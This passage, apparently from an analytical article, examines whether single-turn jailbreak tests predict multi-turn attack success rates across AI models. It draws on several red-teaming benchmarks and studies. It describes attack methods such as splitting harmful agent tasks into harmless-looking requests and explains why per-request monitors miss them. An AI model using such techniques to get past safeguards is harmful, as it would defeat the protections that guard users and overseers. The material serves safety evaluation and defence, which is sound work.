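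| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 7.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 8.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 10.6 |

Among the open-weight models, the rank correlation between single-turn and multi-turn rates is about 0.62. Gemma 3 1B lowers it considerably, as one model did among the closed models, and without it the correlation is 0.83. The other models again split at a single-turn rate of 10%. The three models below 10% had multi-turn rates of 40% to 54%, and four of the five above it had rates of 80% or more. A single-turn rate below 10% was still much less reassuring than it was for the closed models, where the nine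 models below 10% had multi-turn rates of at most 25%.

Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's small gap to Google's emphasis on safety training, but the model's size could also explain it. Gemma 3 1B has about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is by far the smallest of the eight models. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or answer too badly for the scorer to count the attack as a success. Counting only successful attacks doesn't show whether a model refused or was unable to help.

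For the other seven models, $k$ lies between 7.7 and 14.6. It varies less than in the closed set but is higher, so a conversion fitted to the open models would overestimate failure rates for closed ones. With a $k$ of 10, the forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 20%, nearly double its measured rate. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference in $k$.

The breakdown by strategy helps rule out noise in the multi-turn results as an explanation for the reordering. Any two of the five strategies ranked the eight open-weight models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.88. Some agreement is likely because the strategies share their goals, attacker and scorer. Even so, any one strategy alone would have come much closer to the full multi-turn ranking than the single-turn test did.

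Among the closed models, the choice of strategy also mattered less than the choice of model. Average ASR ranged from 20% for the least effective strategy to 30% for the most effective. Within each strategy, Cisco found differences of 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models.

### Does failing the short test guarantee failing the long one?

Nova 2 Lite's results are evidence against the claim in the practitioner's memo that a model which fails single-turn tests will certainly fail multi-turn ones. The model failed on about a third of the single-turn prompts but had the lowest multi-turn ASR of the 15 models. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is within sampling error, but its place in the low-risk group is not in doubt. Nova Lite and Nova Micro, also from Amazon, had multi-turn rates less than half their single-turn rates.

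Whether this refutes the memo depends on what "fail" means. If one harmful response is enough, all 23 models in the two studies failed both tests, and the claim holds trivially. A buyer is more likely to set a limit. With a limit of 10%, Nova 2 Lite fails the single-turn test but passes the multi-turn test, so failing the first doesn't guarantee failing the second. The guarantee holds only when both tests contain the same opening prompt and response, which makes it true by definition.

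Cisco doesn't explain the Nova results. The two tests may probe different weaknesses. Many of the single-turn procedures disguise the text of a request, while the multi-turn strategies steer a conversation, and a model can resist one approach but not the other. Content filters outside the model may also have affected the results. Cisco warns that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't switch off, though it doesn't name the providers. A filter that reads the whole conversation might catch a long attack more easily than a disguised prompt.

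### Switching reasoning on

Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice in the results because users can switch its reasoning mode on or off. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem in text before it answers. The two sets of results are the closest thing in either study to a before-and-after comparison, so they come closest to addressing the question Prentice asked about drug trials.

With reasoning on, single-turn ASR fell from 34.15% to 23.98% and multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. The single-turn test correctly showed an improvement but greatly understated the multi-turn benefit, because $k$ also fell, from about 5 to 2. If $k$ had stayed at about 5, the single-turn improvement would have lowered multi-turn ASR only to about 76%.

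Most of the benefit therefore didn't show up in the single-turn score, so the score fails Prentice's condition for this change. A developer who saw only the ten-point single-turn improvement might decide that reasoning mode wasn't worth the extra computation. This is a single comparison, but Cisco's leaderboard also lists Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.20 in both modes, so the company could check whether the pattern repeats.

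### Turns, topics and labels

Both studies attribute the gap between the two rates mainly to the extra turns. Neither can isolate that effect, because the single prompts and the conversations differed in content. The leaderboard sorts single prompts into 21 content types and multi-turn attacks into 96 categories. Across the 15 closed models, Cisco reports multi-turn ASRs from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, so a different mix of subjects could change a model's total by many points even with the same number of turns.

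This affects the ranking less if a harder subject raises every model's ASR by a similar amount than if models have different weak subjects. The data include too few attacks to tell which is the case. Most combinations of model and category contain five attacks, so the ASR for any one of them can only be a multiple of 20%. Reweighting each model's multi-turn results to match the subjects of its single-turn prompts would be unreliable for the same reason. A matched test avoids the problem by keeping the task the same.

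The success labels are also uncertain, because the Cisco report takes them from the company's existing data without rechecking them or stating how many came from people and how many from software. Errors would matter most for the safest models. Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn ASR of 2.19% is about the same as the false-alarm rate that Timm and colleagues measured for their own judge, so most of those failures could be false alarms if a similar judge labeled them. If the true single-turn rate were 1%, $k$ for that model would be about 12 instead of 5.

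The earlier study used GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and scorer, which Chang and colleagues describe as a way to keep the assessment objective. This could make the assessment less objective, since a model that misunderstands what counts as success would make the same mistake in both roles. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also old by late 2025, and a more capable attacker would probably have raised the multi-turn success rates.

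The size of that study is unclear as well. It reports a total of 499 conversations "across all models", which would be about 12 for each combination of model and strategy. But 12 conversations cannot produce a rate such as the 94.78% reported for one strategy against Mistral Large 2. Either 499 is the number per model or the rates are based on something other than conversations.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells a security product called AI Defense, and in its blog post on the closed models it recommends protection outside the model and says the findings will inform that product. The measurements may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them because the single prompts in the earlier study came from a proprietary database. At least one headline claim is rounded up. Chang and colleagues say that multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often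 as single prompts, but the ratios in their table run from 1.7 to 8.5.

### Data for a second test

An independent set of paired results would help show how far the reordering depends on Cisco's prompts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, covers 54 models in each of two benchmarks, which measure how well safeguards withstand requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Both benchmarks use single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but the headline result for each model combines the two, so it can't be used to test whether single-turn results predict multi-turn ones. On the chemical benchmark, the combined figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's November 2026 public attack contest has a similar limitation, since its overall success rate of 2.8% per user message pools opening messages with later ones.

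Cisco may have to make the larger comparison. By August 2026 its leaderboard listed single-turn and multi-turn results for 107 models. If the correlation across all of them were again 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would narrow to roughly 0.34 to 0.63. The leaderboard also breaks results down by procedure, so Cisco could check whether its direct questions alone rank the models better than the full set of 55 procedures does. Those questions are the closest match to Beyer and colleagues' plain requests.

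## The same harmful task put in one turn and in several

Cisco's results can't separate the effect of extra turns from differences in content. A matched test can do so if it uses the same harmful intent, model and judge for the single-turn and multi-turn versions, and allows the attacker the same number of queries in each. An attacker who got ten tries at a conversation and one at a single prompt would do better in conversation even if the number of turns made no difference. Wording is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because spreading a request over several messages usually means rewriting it.

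Matching also lets a tester look at individual intents. Let $a$ be the share of intents on which a model fails in both forms, $b$ the share on which it fails only in one turn, and $c$ the share on which it fails only over several. The single-turn rate is $a+b$ and the multi-turn rate is $a+c$, so the gap between them is $c-b$, which can be close to zero while $b$ and $c$ are both large. A tester who wants to know which intents will fail over several turns needs a different number, the share of multi-turn failures that the single-turn test also finds:

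$$\text{recall}=\frac{a}{a+c}.$$

### Identical text, sent whole or in pieces

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) built disguised harmful requests that can be sent in one message or split across several with almost no change to the text. They tested both forms on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the results for 382 requests by hand.

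On average, 21.0% of the attacks succeeded in one turn and 24.1% over several. Individual models showed larger differences, in both directions. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only in one. Recall was therefore about 55%, so a single-turn test would have missed nearly half of the attacks that worked over several turns. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked in one, and a third of the successful attacks worked only in one.

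Some of the multi-turn attacks may have failed on GPT-3.5 because it couldn't follow them. It understood 25% of the attacks in one turn and 16.7% over several. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only attacks that the models understood, the average success rates rose to 28.7% in one turn and 36.1% over several, and the gap more than doubled.

Chance could account for much of the disagreement between the two forms, because the team ran each prompt only once in each form. Suppose a vulnerable prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each run in either form. Among prompts that succeed at least once in two runs, the share that succeed exactly once is $2(1-p)/(2-p)$. This share is one half when $p$ is two-thirds, so chance alone could produce the 50% disagreement seen with Claude 3 Opus.

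For Claude 3 Opus, five times as many attacks worked only over several turns as worked only in one. That is harder to explain by chance, but the percentages are exact twelfths, so they could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, with five that worked only over several turns and one that worked only in a single turn. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but doubt that random variation explains the whole effect. Their doubt is reasonable for the eight models together, but not for any one model. They report success rates averaged across models, which don't show whether the single-turn test would have ranked the models correctly.

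The form of an attack also affected filters placed in front of a model. One filter built on GPT-4 blocked every multi-turn attack but let through 51.8% of single-message attacks. It also blocked 96.1% of completely harmless multi-turn prompts, so it is useless in practice. Still, a filter like this could produce results like those of Amazon's Nova models in Cisco's tests.

### The same intents with different prompts

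Larger studies usually match the intent but not the text. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful intents and compared conversations of two to six turns with single prompts aimed at the same intents. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five harm categories with the lowest single-turn ASR, moving to six turns raised ASR by up to 44.8 percentage points, so a tester who skipped those categories because they looked safe would have missed a serious weakness.

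But the 44.8-point increase is probably too high. Song and colleagues kept multi-turn attacks that had succeeded in at least 75% of trials against their development models, while a different generator wrote the single-turn prompts. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn scores inflates the increase further, because some of those scores will be low by chance and would rise on any second test.

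A smaller experiment in the same study avoids most of this problem. Song and colleagues had their generators write conversations for 50 new intents, apparently without discarding the ones that failed.

| Model | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Scores were 3 to 13 points higher when the task was spread over two to six turns instead of put in one. These results can't show whether single-turn tests rank models well, because DeepSeek's higher single-turn score reflects three extra failures out of 50, and a different model is most vulnerable in each of the two multi-turn columns.

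Song and colleagues also found large differences between subjects. Multi-turn ASR was at least 79% for high-risk medical or financial advice and for phishing, but as low as 60% for manipulation and other risks of interacting with AI. Those figures combine five models, so they don't show whether the models are weak on the same subjects.

The models whose safety falls most with extra turns can also differ between studies. *SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 models on harmful requests that included images and found that risk generally rose with the number of turns. From one turn to two, it rose more for Gemma 3 models of every size tested than for other models. But among the eight open-weight models Cisco tested, Gemma 3 1B had the smallest gap between single-turn and multi-turn results.

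The age of the single-turn prompts may also matter. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) tested agents built on GPT-4 Turbo with three sets of prompts. On the two older sets, the agents were more likely to behave unsafely over several turns than in one, but this was not true of the set published after the model. This may be because the model's safety training had covered attacks like those in the older sets, in which case its single-turn scores on them would overstate its general resistance.

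### How much the attempts and the judge can change

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly multi-turn results depend on the search budget and the judge. The researchers ran five published attack methods against four models on 159 harmful behaviours. They first ran each method with its usual settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. One method's attack success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points under the smaller budget, while another's hardly changed.

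The judge made an even larger difference. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, one method's ASR against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. With both the smaller budget and the stricter judging, another method's ASR against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 11.3%. Compared with a single-turn ASR of 20%, a result of 81.1% would suggest that conversation is far more dangerous, while 11.3% would suggest that it is less dangerous.

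Song and colleagues saw similar swings with MultiBreak's own attacks. One judge scored 83.3% of first attempts against DeepSeek-R1 7B as successful, and another scored 26.6%. With ten attempts per attack, the second judge's figure rose to 77.9%.

Zhang and colleagues didn't include a single-turn test, so their results can't show the effect of using several turns. They do show that part of the ranking of models by ASR can stay the same under changes to the test that make the ASR values themselves almost meaningless. GPT-5 had the lowest ASR of the four models for every method, under both budgets and both ways of judging. The order of the other three depended on the method.

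A large attack budget can also hide differences between models. With one method, the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B was less than three points under the large budget and 17 points under the small one. A single-turn test may therefore look like a poor predictor partly because the multi-turn test gives the attacker so many tries that nearly every model fails.

### Harmful tasks for agents

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 harmful tasks for agents that use tools. The tasks involve files, a computer terminal, a database, a web browser or the note-taking service Notion. Each task is written both as one plain request and as a sequence of two to seven requests that look harmless one at a time. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent completed the task, refused it or failed for some other reason. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share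 of tasks the agent completed.

Even the single-turn version requires more work than an ordinary single-turn test, because an agent may take many actions to carry out one request and the judge has to assess the whole run. The multi-turn version averages 3.19 requests, so testing in one turn cuts the number of requests by about two thirds.

ASR rose for all six models when the team split the tasks across several turns, by an average of 16 points. The team's figures yield single-turn and multi-turn rates for four of the models. The single-turn rate for Gemini 3 Flash is an estimate based on the 16-point average. The last column gives $k$, the equivalent number of independent single-turn attempts, calculated the same way as for Cisco's data.

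| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 37% | 51% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 72% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 66% | 79% | about 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 80% | 88.6% | 1.4 |

ASR rose by 10 points for the fifth model, Seed-1.6, and by 23 for the sixth, Qwen3-Coder.

The four models in the table rank in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Li and colleagues' averages for each tool imply that the other two models' multi-turn rates add up to about 136 points. The rank correlation across all six models is about 0.77 or higher, however that total is split between the two. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but the agreement is stronger than in Cisco's closed set, where the correlation was about 0.5.

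The conversion also varies less, with $k$ between 1.4 and 2.1 here and between 0.2 and 10 in Cisco's closed set. Matching the tasks may partly explain this, but so may the high single-turn failure rates here, since a model that already fails 80% of tasks has little room to get worse.

Even when the two tests agree well on order, the single-turn test may not identify the right tasks. Li and colleagues don't report how the two results match task by task, but their totals imply that the single-turn test's recall for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of multi-turn failures it caught, was between about 23% and 62%. The upper limit assumes that the model also completed over several turns every task it completed in one.

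The size of the gap also depends on the tasks and on who splits them. Li and colleagues repeated the test three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a subset of 100 tasks. ASR averaged 43.3% in one turn and 88.0% over several, with little variation between runs. The multi-turn figure is 16 points higher than on the full benchmark, a larger difference than random selection of the tasks would normally produce. When four human experts split another 100 tasks by hand, ASR rose from 39% to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the benchmark's own sequences, so this result suggests that a more skilled attacker would widen the gap.

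### Why the separate requests give so little away

A test that scored one request from a split task would probably find nothing wrong. Such a test works only if the request is more common in harmful conversations than in harmless ones. For a request $r_t$ at turn $t$, the relevant quantity is

$$L_t=\frac{P(r_t\mid \text{harmful task})}{P(r_t\mid \text{harmless task})}.$$

If people make each request equally often for both purposes, $L_t=1$ at every turn and no single request is evidence of harm. If the requests were also independent, the ratio for the whole conversation would be the product of these ratios, which is still 1. Any evidence therefore has to come from how the requests fit together, as with the empty script that later receives harmful code.

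Real requests won't be perfectly balanced in this way, but MT-AgentRisk comes close by design. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses this benchmark to test monitors. According to the paper, each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one that uses the same tools, and every turn of the harmful one advances the attack. A second benchmark in the study plants harmful instructions in otherwise harmless agent runs. On average, 1.8 of the 6.7 messages and tool results in a run contain the planted instructions, so a test of those parts alone could find the problem.

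*Unsafe Only in Combination* measures this kind of risk by adding and removing ingredients from the same scenario, such as an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that can send data out. With two ingredients, the standard measure of their combined effect is

$$I=p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the failure rate with both present, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ are the rates with only one, and $p_{00}$ is the rate with neither. If an agent fails 40% of the time with both and never otherwise, $I$ is 0.4 and every test of one ingredient returns zero.

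This is consistent with the good ranking in Li and colleagues' results. Their single-turn test stated the whole harmful task in one request, rather than using one piece of a split task, so it measured how readily an agent carries out harm that is evident from the request. Agents that did so more often also tended to complete more of the split tasks.

### The same defence with different effects

Li and colleagues also tested a defence called ToolShield on both the single-turn and multi-turn forms of the tasks. With ToolShield, an agent practises with a new tool in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) before deployment and writes safety notes based on what happened. The notes go into the agent's instructions.

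With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the defence cut single-turn ASR from 44.7% to 9.6% and multi-turn ASR from 72% to 22%. If $k$ had stayed the same, the new single-turn rate would have predicted a multi-turn ASR of about 20%, close to the observed 22%.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the prediction would have been much too optimistic. On samples of 100 tasks, the model's own notes lowered single-turn ASR by 53 points but multi-turn ASR by only 24, from 81% to 57%. Prentice pointed out that in drug trials a surrogate can be valid for one treatment and not for another. Here the method was the same, but the single-turn test predicted the multi-turn result for only one of the two models. The models wrote different notes, which may explain some of the difference.

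### Separating turns from rewording

Li and colleagues changed the wording of each task along with the number of turns, so either could have raised ASR. They partly separated the two by inserting unrelated tasks between the original requests in 70 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. ASR rose as the conversations grew longer, even though the harmful part stayed the same. Splitting the harmful task into more pieces raised ASR further.

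*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) used a more direct control, though it studied ability rather than safety. It tested 15 models on 600 ordinary tasks, including programming, arithmetic and writing summaries. Each model received the tasks in three forms: the original instruction, the same information revealed piece by piece over several turns, and all the pieces listed in one message. The list is the control because it keeps the rewording but removes the extra turns.

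Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the list in one message, but performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived over several turns. Rewording therefore explained little of the loss. A safety test could use the same control by sending all the requests from a split task in one message. If an agent refused that message but completed the sequence, the extra turns would explain the failure. If it completed both, the rewording alone could have been enough to get past its safeguards.

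Laban and Hayashi also ran every version ten times. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction was about 50 points over several turns, more than double the gap in a single turn. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even with settings that made the models' word choice as predictable as possible. Matched safety tests that run each form only once, as Gibbs and colleagues' did, could therefore misclassify many individual intents.

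Loss of ability probably lowered ASR in Li and colleagues' multi-turn tests too. In 302 of the 2,190 runs, the agent neither completed nor refused the task, and 74% of those were technical failures. A more capable version of the same agent might complete some of those tasks.

Laban and Hayashi's results also show that a single-turn test is more likely to rank models well when their scores on it vary widely. Across the five types of task that all 15 models attempted, the rank correlation between performance on the original instruction and performance over several turns is 0.90. It is 0.95 for programming, where single-turn scores ranged from 19% to 99%. It is only 0.54 for tasks that require calls to software tools, where 14 of the 15 models scored between 83% and 99% in one turn. Over several turns on those tasks, Cohere's Command A fell from 98.5% to 72.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to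 36.3%. Single-turn tests of plain harmful requests have the same weakness, except that scores cluster at the low end because nearly every model refuses.

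## How much of a conversation is needed to reproduce its failure

The comparisons so far add turns to a harmful request. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) instead cut messages from conversations that had ended in failure. If the last message alone still produces the failure, a single-turn test can reproduce it, even though it took several turns to find.

The measurement starts from a turn $j$, usually the last, where the judge gave the model's response a score of $v_j$. The researchers send only the $k$ most recent attacker messages, word for word, in a new conversation. The model writes new responses, and the judge's new score is $\tilde v_{j,k}$. The shorter version counts as reproducing the failure if this score is no more than a set tolerance $\epsilon$ below the original. The effective horizon is the smallest $k$ that passes:

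$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k:\tilde v_{j,k}\ge v_j-\epsilon\}.$$

The horizon divided by $j$ is the share of the messages needed, so a ratio of 1 means all of them were needed. The horizon is undefined if even the full sequence does not reach the original score.

In one five-turn conversation, the judge scored the responses 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, where 5 counts as a success for the attacker. When only the last message was sent, the response scored 4. When the last two were sent, it scored 5, so the horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4. With a tolerance of one point, a score of 4 would have been close enough, and the horizon would have been 1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the judge and the tolerance.

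### About half the messages

Wei and colleagues applied two published attack methods to 200 harmful requests, in conversations of at most five turns. They used one method against Llama 3.3 70B and the other against Llama 3.1 8B.

For successful two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with the first method and 0.68 with the second. The ratio for a two-turn conversation is 0.5 if the last message alone reproduces the failure and 1 if both turns are needed. If the last message alone reproduces a share $s$ of the failures, the average is $0.5s+(1-s)$, or $1-s/2$. The last message alone therefore reproduced about 54% of the failures with the first method and 64% with the second.

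Longer conversations had average ratios of about 0.5 to 0.6. Few of the first method's attacks had succeeded at turn five, so the team ran it again on 1,500 requests and obtained 111 such cases. Their average ratio was 0.512, so two to three of the five messages were enough on average. Given this average, the share of the 111 that needed only the last message could be anywhere from zero, if every conversation needed two or three messages, to 61%, if all the others needed five.

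Partly successful attacks gave similar results. For attacks that peaked at a score of 4, Wei and colleagues measured how many messages it took to reach 4 again. The average ratio was 0.729 when the peak came at turn two and 0.533 when it came at turn five.

When the last message alone reproduces the failure, the conversation served mainly to find an effective prompt, as Beyer and colleagues' attack suite does, so single-turn testing could in principle find the failure too. Single-turn tests can't find the other failures, because those depend on at least one earlier exchange. A test made from the last messages of the two-turn attacks would have a recall of 54% or 64%, close to the 55% that Gibbs and colleagues' results give for Claude 3 Opus.

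### From a short replay to a usable test

The attacker wrote each last message after reading the model's earlier replies. Wei and colleagues point out that a message can help the attacker find later ones even if the replay doesn't need it. A shortened case therefore saves nothing the first time. Replaying every possible length of a five-turn conversation takes $1+2+3+4+5=15$ calls to the model. After that, the shortened version saves about 2.4 calls per use, so the tester makes up for those 15 calls after six or seven uses. That could be worthwhile for a permanent set of test cases but not for a single assessment.

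The replays also cover only attacks that succeeded or partly succeeded. A useful predictor must separate these attacks from conversations that stay safe, but Wei and colleagues didn't measure how often the last message of a safe conversation causes a failure when sent alone.

The results also don't show whether a last-message test would rank models correctly, because each attack method had only one target model. Suppose model A fails in 20% of conversations and the last message alone reproduces 90% of those failures, while model B fails in 30% and the last message alone reproduces half. The single-turn failure rates would be 18% for A and 15% for B, so the test would wrongly rank B as safer.

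Chance tends to make the horizon look shorter than it is. The horizon is the shortest length that works, and the model's responses vary between runs, so each extra length tested adds another opportunity for a replay to succeed by luck. Suppose a five-message attack always works in full, but each of the four shorter versions works only one time in five. At least one of the four will succeed in 59% of cases, and the average ratio of horizon to full length will be 0.67, even though no shortened version is reliable. A single replay can also fail by bad luck, which makes the horizon look longer. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get more robust estimates.

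The two-turn figures avoid the first problem because they involve only one shorter version. But 54% could mean that the last message reliably reproduces just over half the failures, or that it reproduces every failure about half the time. The figure is also too high if the average leaves out conversations with an undefined horizon. If those made up a tenth of the total, including them would lower the figure to 49%.

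Removing messages only from the beginning can also make the horizon look too long. If an attack needs only its first and last messages, its horizon is still the full length of the conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of the model's replies anywhere in a finished conversation, then replays the user messages that followed.

### Failure as a state of the conversation

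*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation of multi-turn failure, in which the conversation history puts the model into a state that makes it more or less likely to refuse, and each turn changes that state. The paper's framework, STAR, runs controlled conversations of up to seven turns. On 50 harmful requests, failure rates across five models, all now old, ranged from 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

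To test whether the conversation history causes failures, the team kept the final request fixed and changed what came before it. The model complied less when they shuffled the earlier parts of the conversation, shortened each part or inserted a refusal.

A conversation's history can have a large effect even when the effective horizon is short, because it can make failure more likely without being necessary for it. Suppose a message causes a failure 55% of the time when sent alone and 95% of the time with its history. Wei and colleagues' method would usually give this failure a horizon of 1, while the STAR experiment would show a large effect of history, and both results would be correct.

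The findings conflict over how many failures conversation history explains. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* has two versions of its abstract. The version on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the study, attributes many multi-turn failures to the conversation's changing state "rather than isolated prompt vulnerabilities". The version in the paper makes the weaker claim that analysing prompts alone doesn't fully capture these failures. But the paper also states that multi-turn failure "cannot be attributed to isolated prompts", which is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' two-turn results.

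It is also hard to reconcile with STAR's own results. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that when they removed the conversation history from their tests of Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell by 25.5% from 94%, so about 70% of the harmful requests still led to a failure. However, they made up to seven attempts at each request. If the attempts were independent, a total of 70% would correspond to about 16% per attempt, so a test with one attempt per request would have found far fewer failures.

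Llama 3 8B's internal state seems to change quickly during the conversation. The team measured how strongly the model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with refusal. The score was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn and about zero by the third. Nearly all of the drop came in the first turn, but that turn also reworded the request, so the new wording may account for much of it.

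*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similarly abrupt change at the other end of the conversation. The experiment showed a model only the last few turns of a successful attack and measured whether its internal activity marked the final response as harmful. It did so less as more turns were included, usually with a sharp drop between one turn and two. This fits with horizons that are short but often longer than one message, although the experiment did not measure whether the model would refuse.

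More history doesn't always make a failure more likely, so a tester can't assume that adding earlier turns makes a test stricter. In the STAR experiment, the model complied more with only the last part of the earlier conversation than with the last two parts.

### When the last message is harmless

In ordinary use, the last message may contain no sign of danger. For *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) wrote 195 everyday conversations in which the user means no harm but something in an earlier turn makes the final plan unsafe. In one example, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to cut tomatoes on the same board.

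For 60 of these cases, the team changed one earlier message so that the danger was either present or absent, and kept the final request the same. GPT-6 Sol advised going ahead in 17.2% of trials when the danger was present and 85.0% when it was absent. Across four models, removing the danger raised this rate by 64 to 72 percentage points. The final request alone can't predict these differences, because it is identical in both versions.

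The earlier information is necessary, but it may not have to arrive over several turns. Deng and colleagues also put all of a conversation's user messages and images into one request, much like the control Laban and Hayashi used. Across 16 models, the average share of cases handled safely barely changed, from 57.4% to 56.2%, though changes for individual models ranged from −10.8 to +6.5 points. The rank correlation between the two versions, based on the published scores, is 0.98. The wide spread of scores, from about 3% to 93%, makes a high correlation easier to get, but this is still the closest agreement in any of the paired tests.

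A single-turn test can therefore work well if its one prompt contains everything the user said. But the user's messages in DailySafe were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) found that attack conversations rewritten as one prompt can succeed as often as the originals, though it ran one experiment per model and compared the best of three rewrites with a single original.

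### Replaying a case on another model

A shortened case is most valuable if it also triggers the failure in models other than its original target. Wei and colleagues replayed each case only on that target, so they didn't test this.

The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who created 880 conversations using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the target, then ran them in full on GPT-5 as well. The average success rate differed little between the two models. According to one judge, 36.5% of the conversations succeeded on gpt-oss-20b and 32.4% on GPT-5. A second judge gave 53.5% and 54.9%.

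These averages don't show whether the same conversations succeeded on both models. Under the first judge's figures, anywhere from 0% to 89% of the conversations that succeeded on gpt-oss-20b could also have succeeded on GPT-5. A developer who wants to reuse individual cases needs to know this overlap.

The choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. When Song and colleagues ran their main set of conversations on five models, the same two judges ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.7. A tester who used only one judge could be wrong about which models the cases work on.

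Shortened cases may transfer less well to other models than whole conversations do. An attacker writes the last message in response to one model's replies, and another model's replies might have called for a different message. A whole conversation at least lets the new model respond to the earlier messages before it reaches the last one. A tester could check this by running the short and full versions several times each on a second model and comparing the results case by case. A tester could also keep the whole recorded history and score only the next response, which avoids having to decide how much to cut.

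## One-turn tests that start from a recorded conversation

A recorded-prefix test cuts a stored conversation just after one of the user's messages and scores only the model's next response. In a test at turn ten, the model reads 19 messages and writes one. Running the conversation from the start would take ten calls and about five times as much reading, assuming messages of equal length. A tester can also reuse the stored conversation for every new model.

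The meaning of the score depends on the recorded history. If every earlier response was safe, the test estimates the hazard at that turn, which a prompt without history can do only for the first turn. If the history contains a failure, the test measures whether the model recovers from it. Anthropic has used recorded conversations mainly to measure recovery, while OpenAI has used them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

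### Users at risk of self-harm

In a December 2025 post on user well-being, Anthropic published results from three kinds of test on how its Claude models respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. The first uses single messages that involve clear risk. The second runs whole conversations and checks, for example, whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing. In the third, Anthropic asked each model to continue real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier responses in these conversations and had sometimes handled the situation badly.

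| Model | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Recorded conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The figures are the percentages of responses that were appropriate. Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three models, failed twice as often as Opus 4.5 on single messages and seven times as often on recorded conversations. A developer who looked only at single messages would have seen three models within 1.5 percentage points of each other and missed most of the improvement.

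The recorded and simulated tests rank the three models in the same order, though this would happen by chance one time in six. The scores themselves agree less well. Opus 4.1 did 20 points worse on recorded conversations than on simulated ones, while Opus 4.5 did five points better. Anthropic says the recorded test is harder because a model reads the earlier responses as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. But the recorded test scores only one response, whereas a simulated conversation gives the model several chances to fail.

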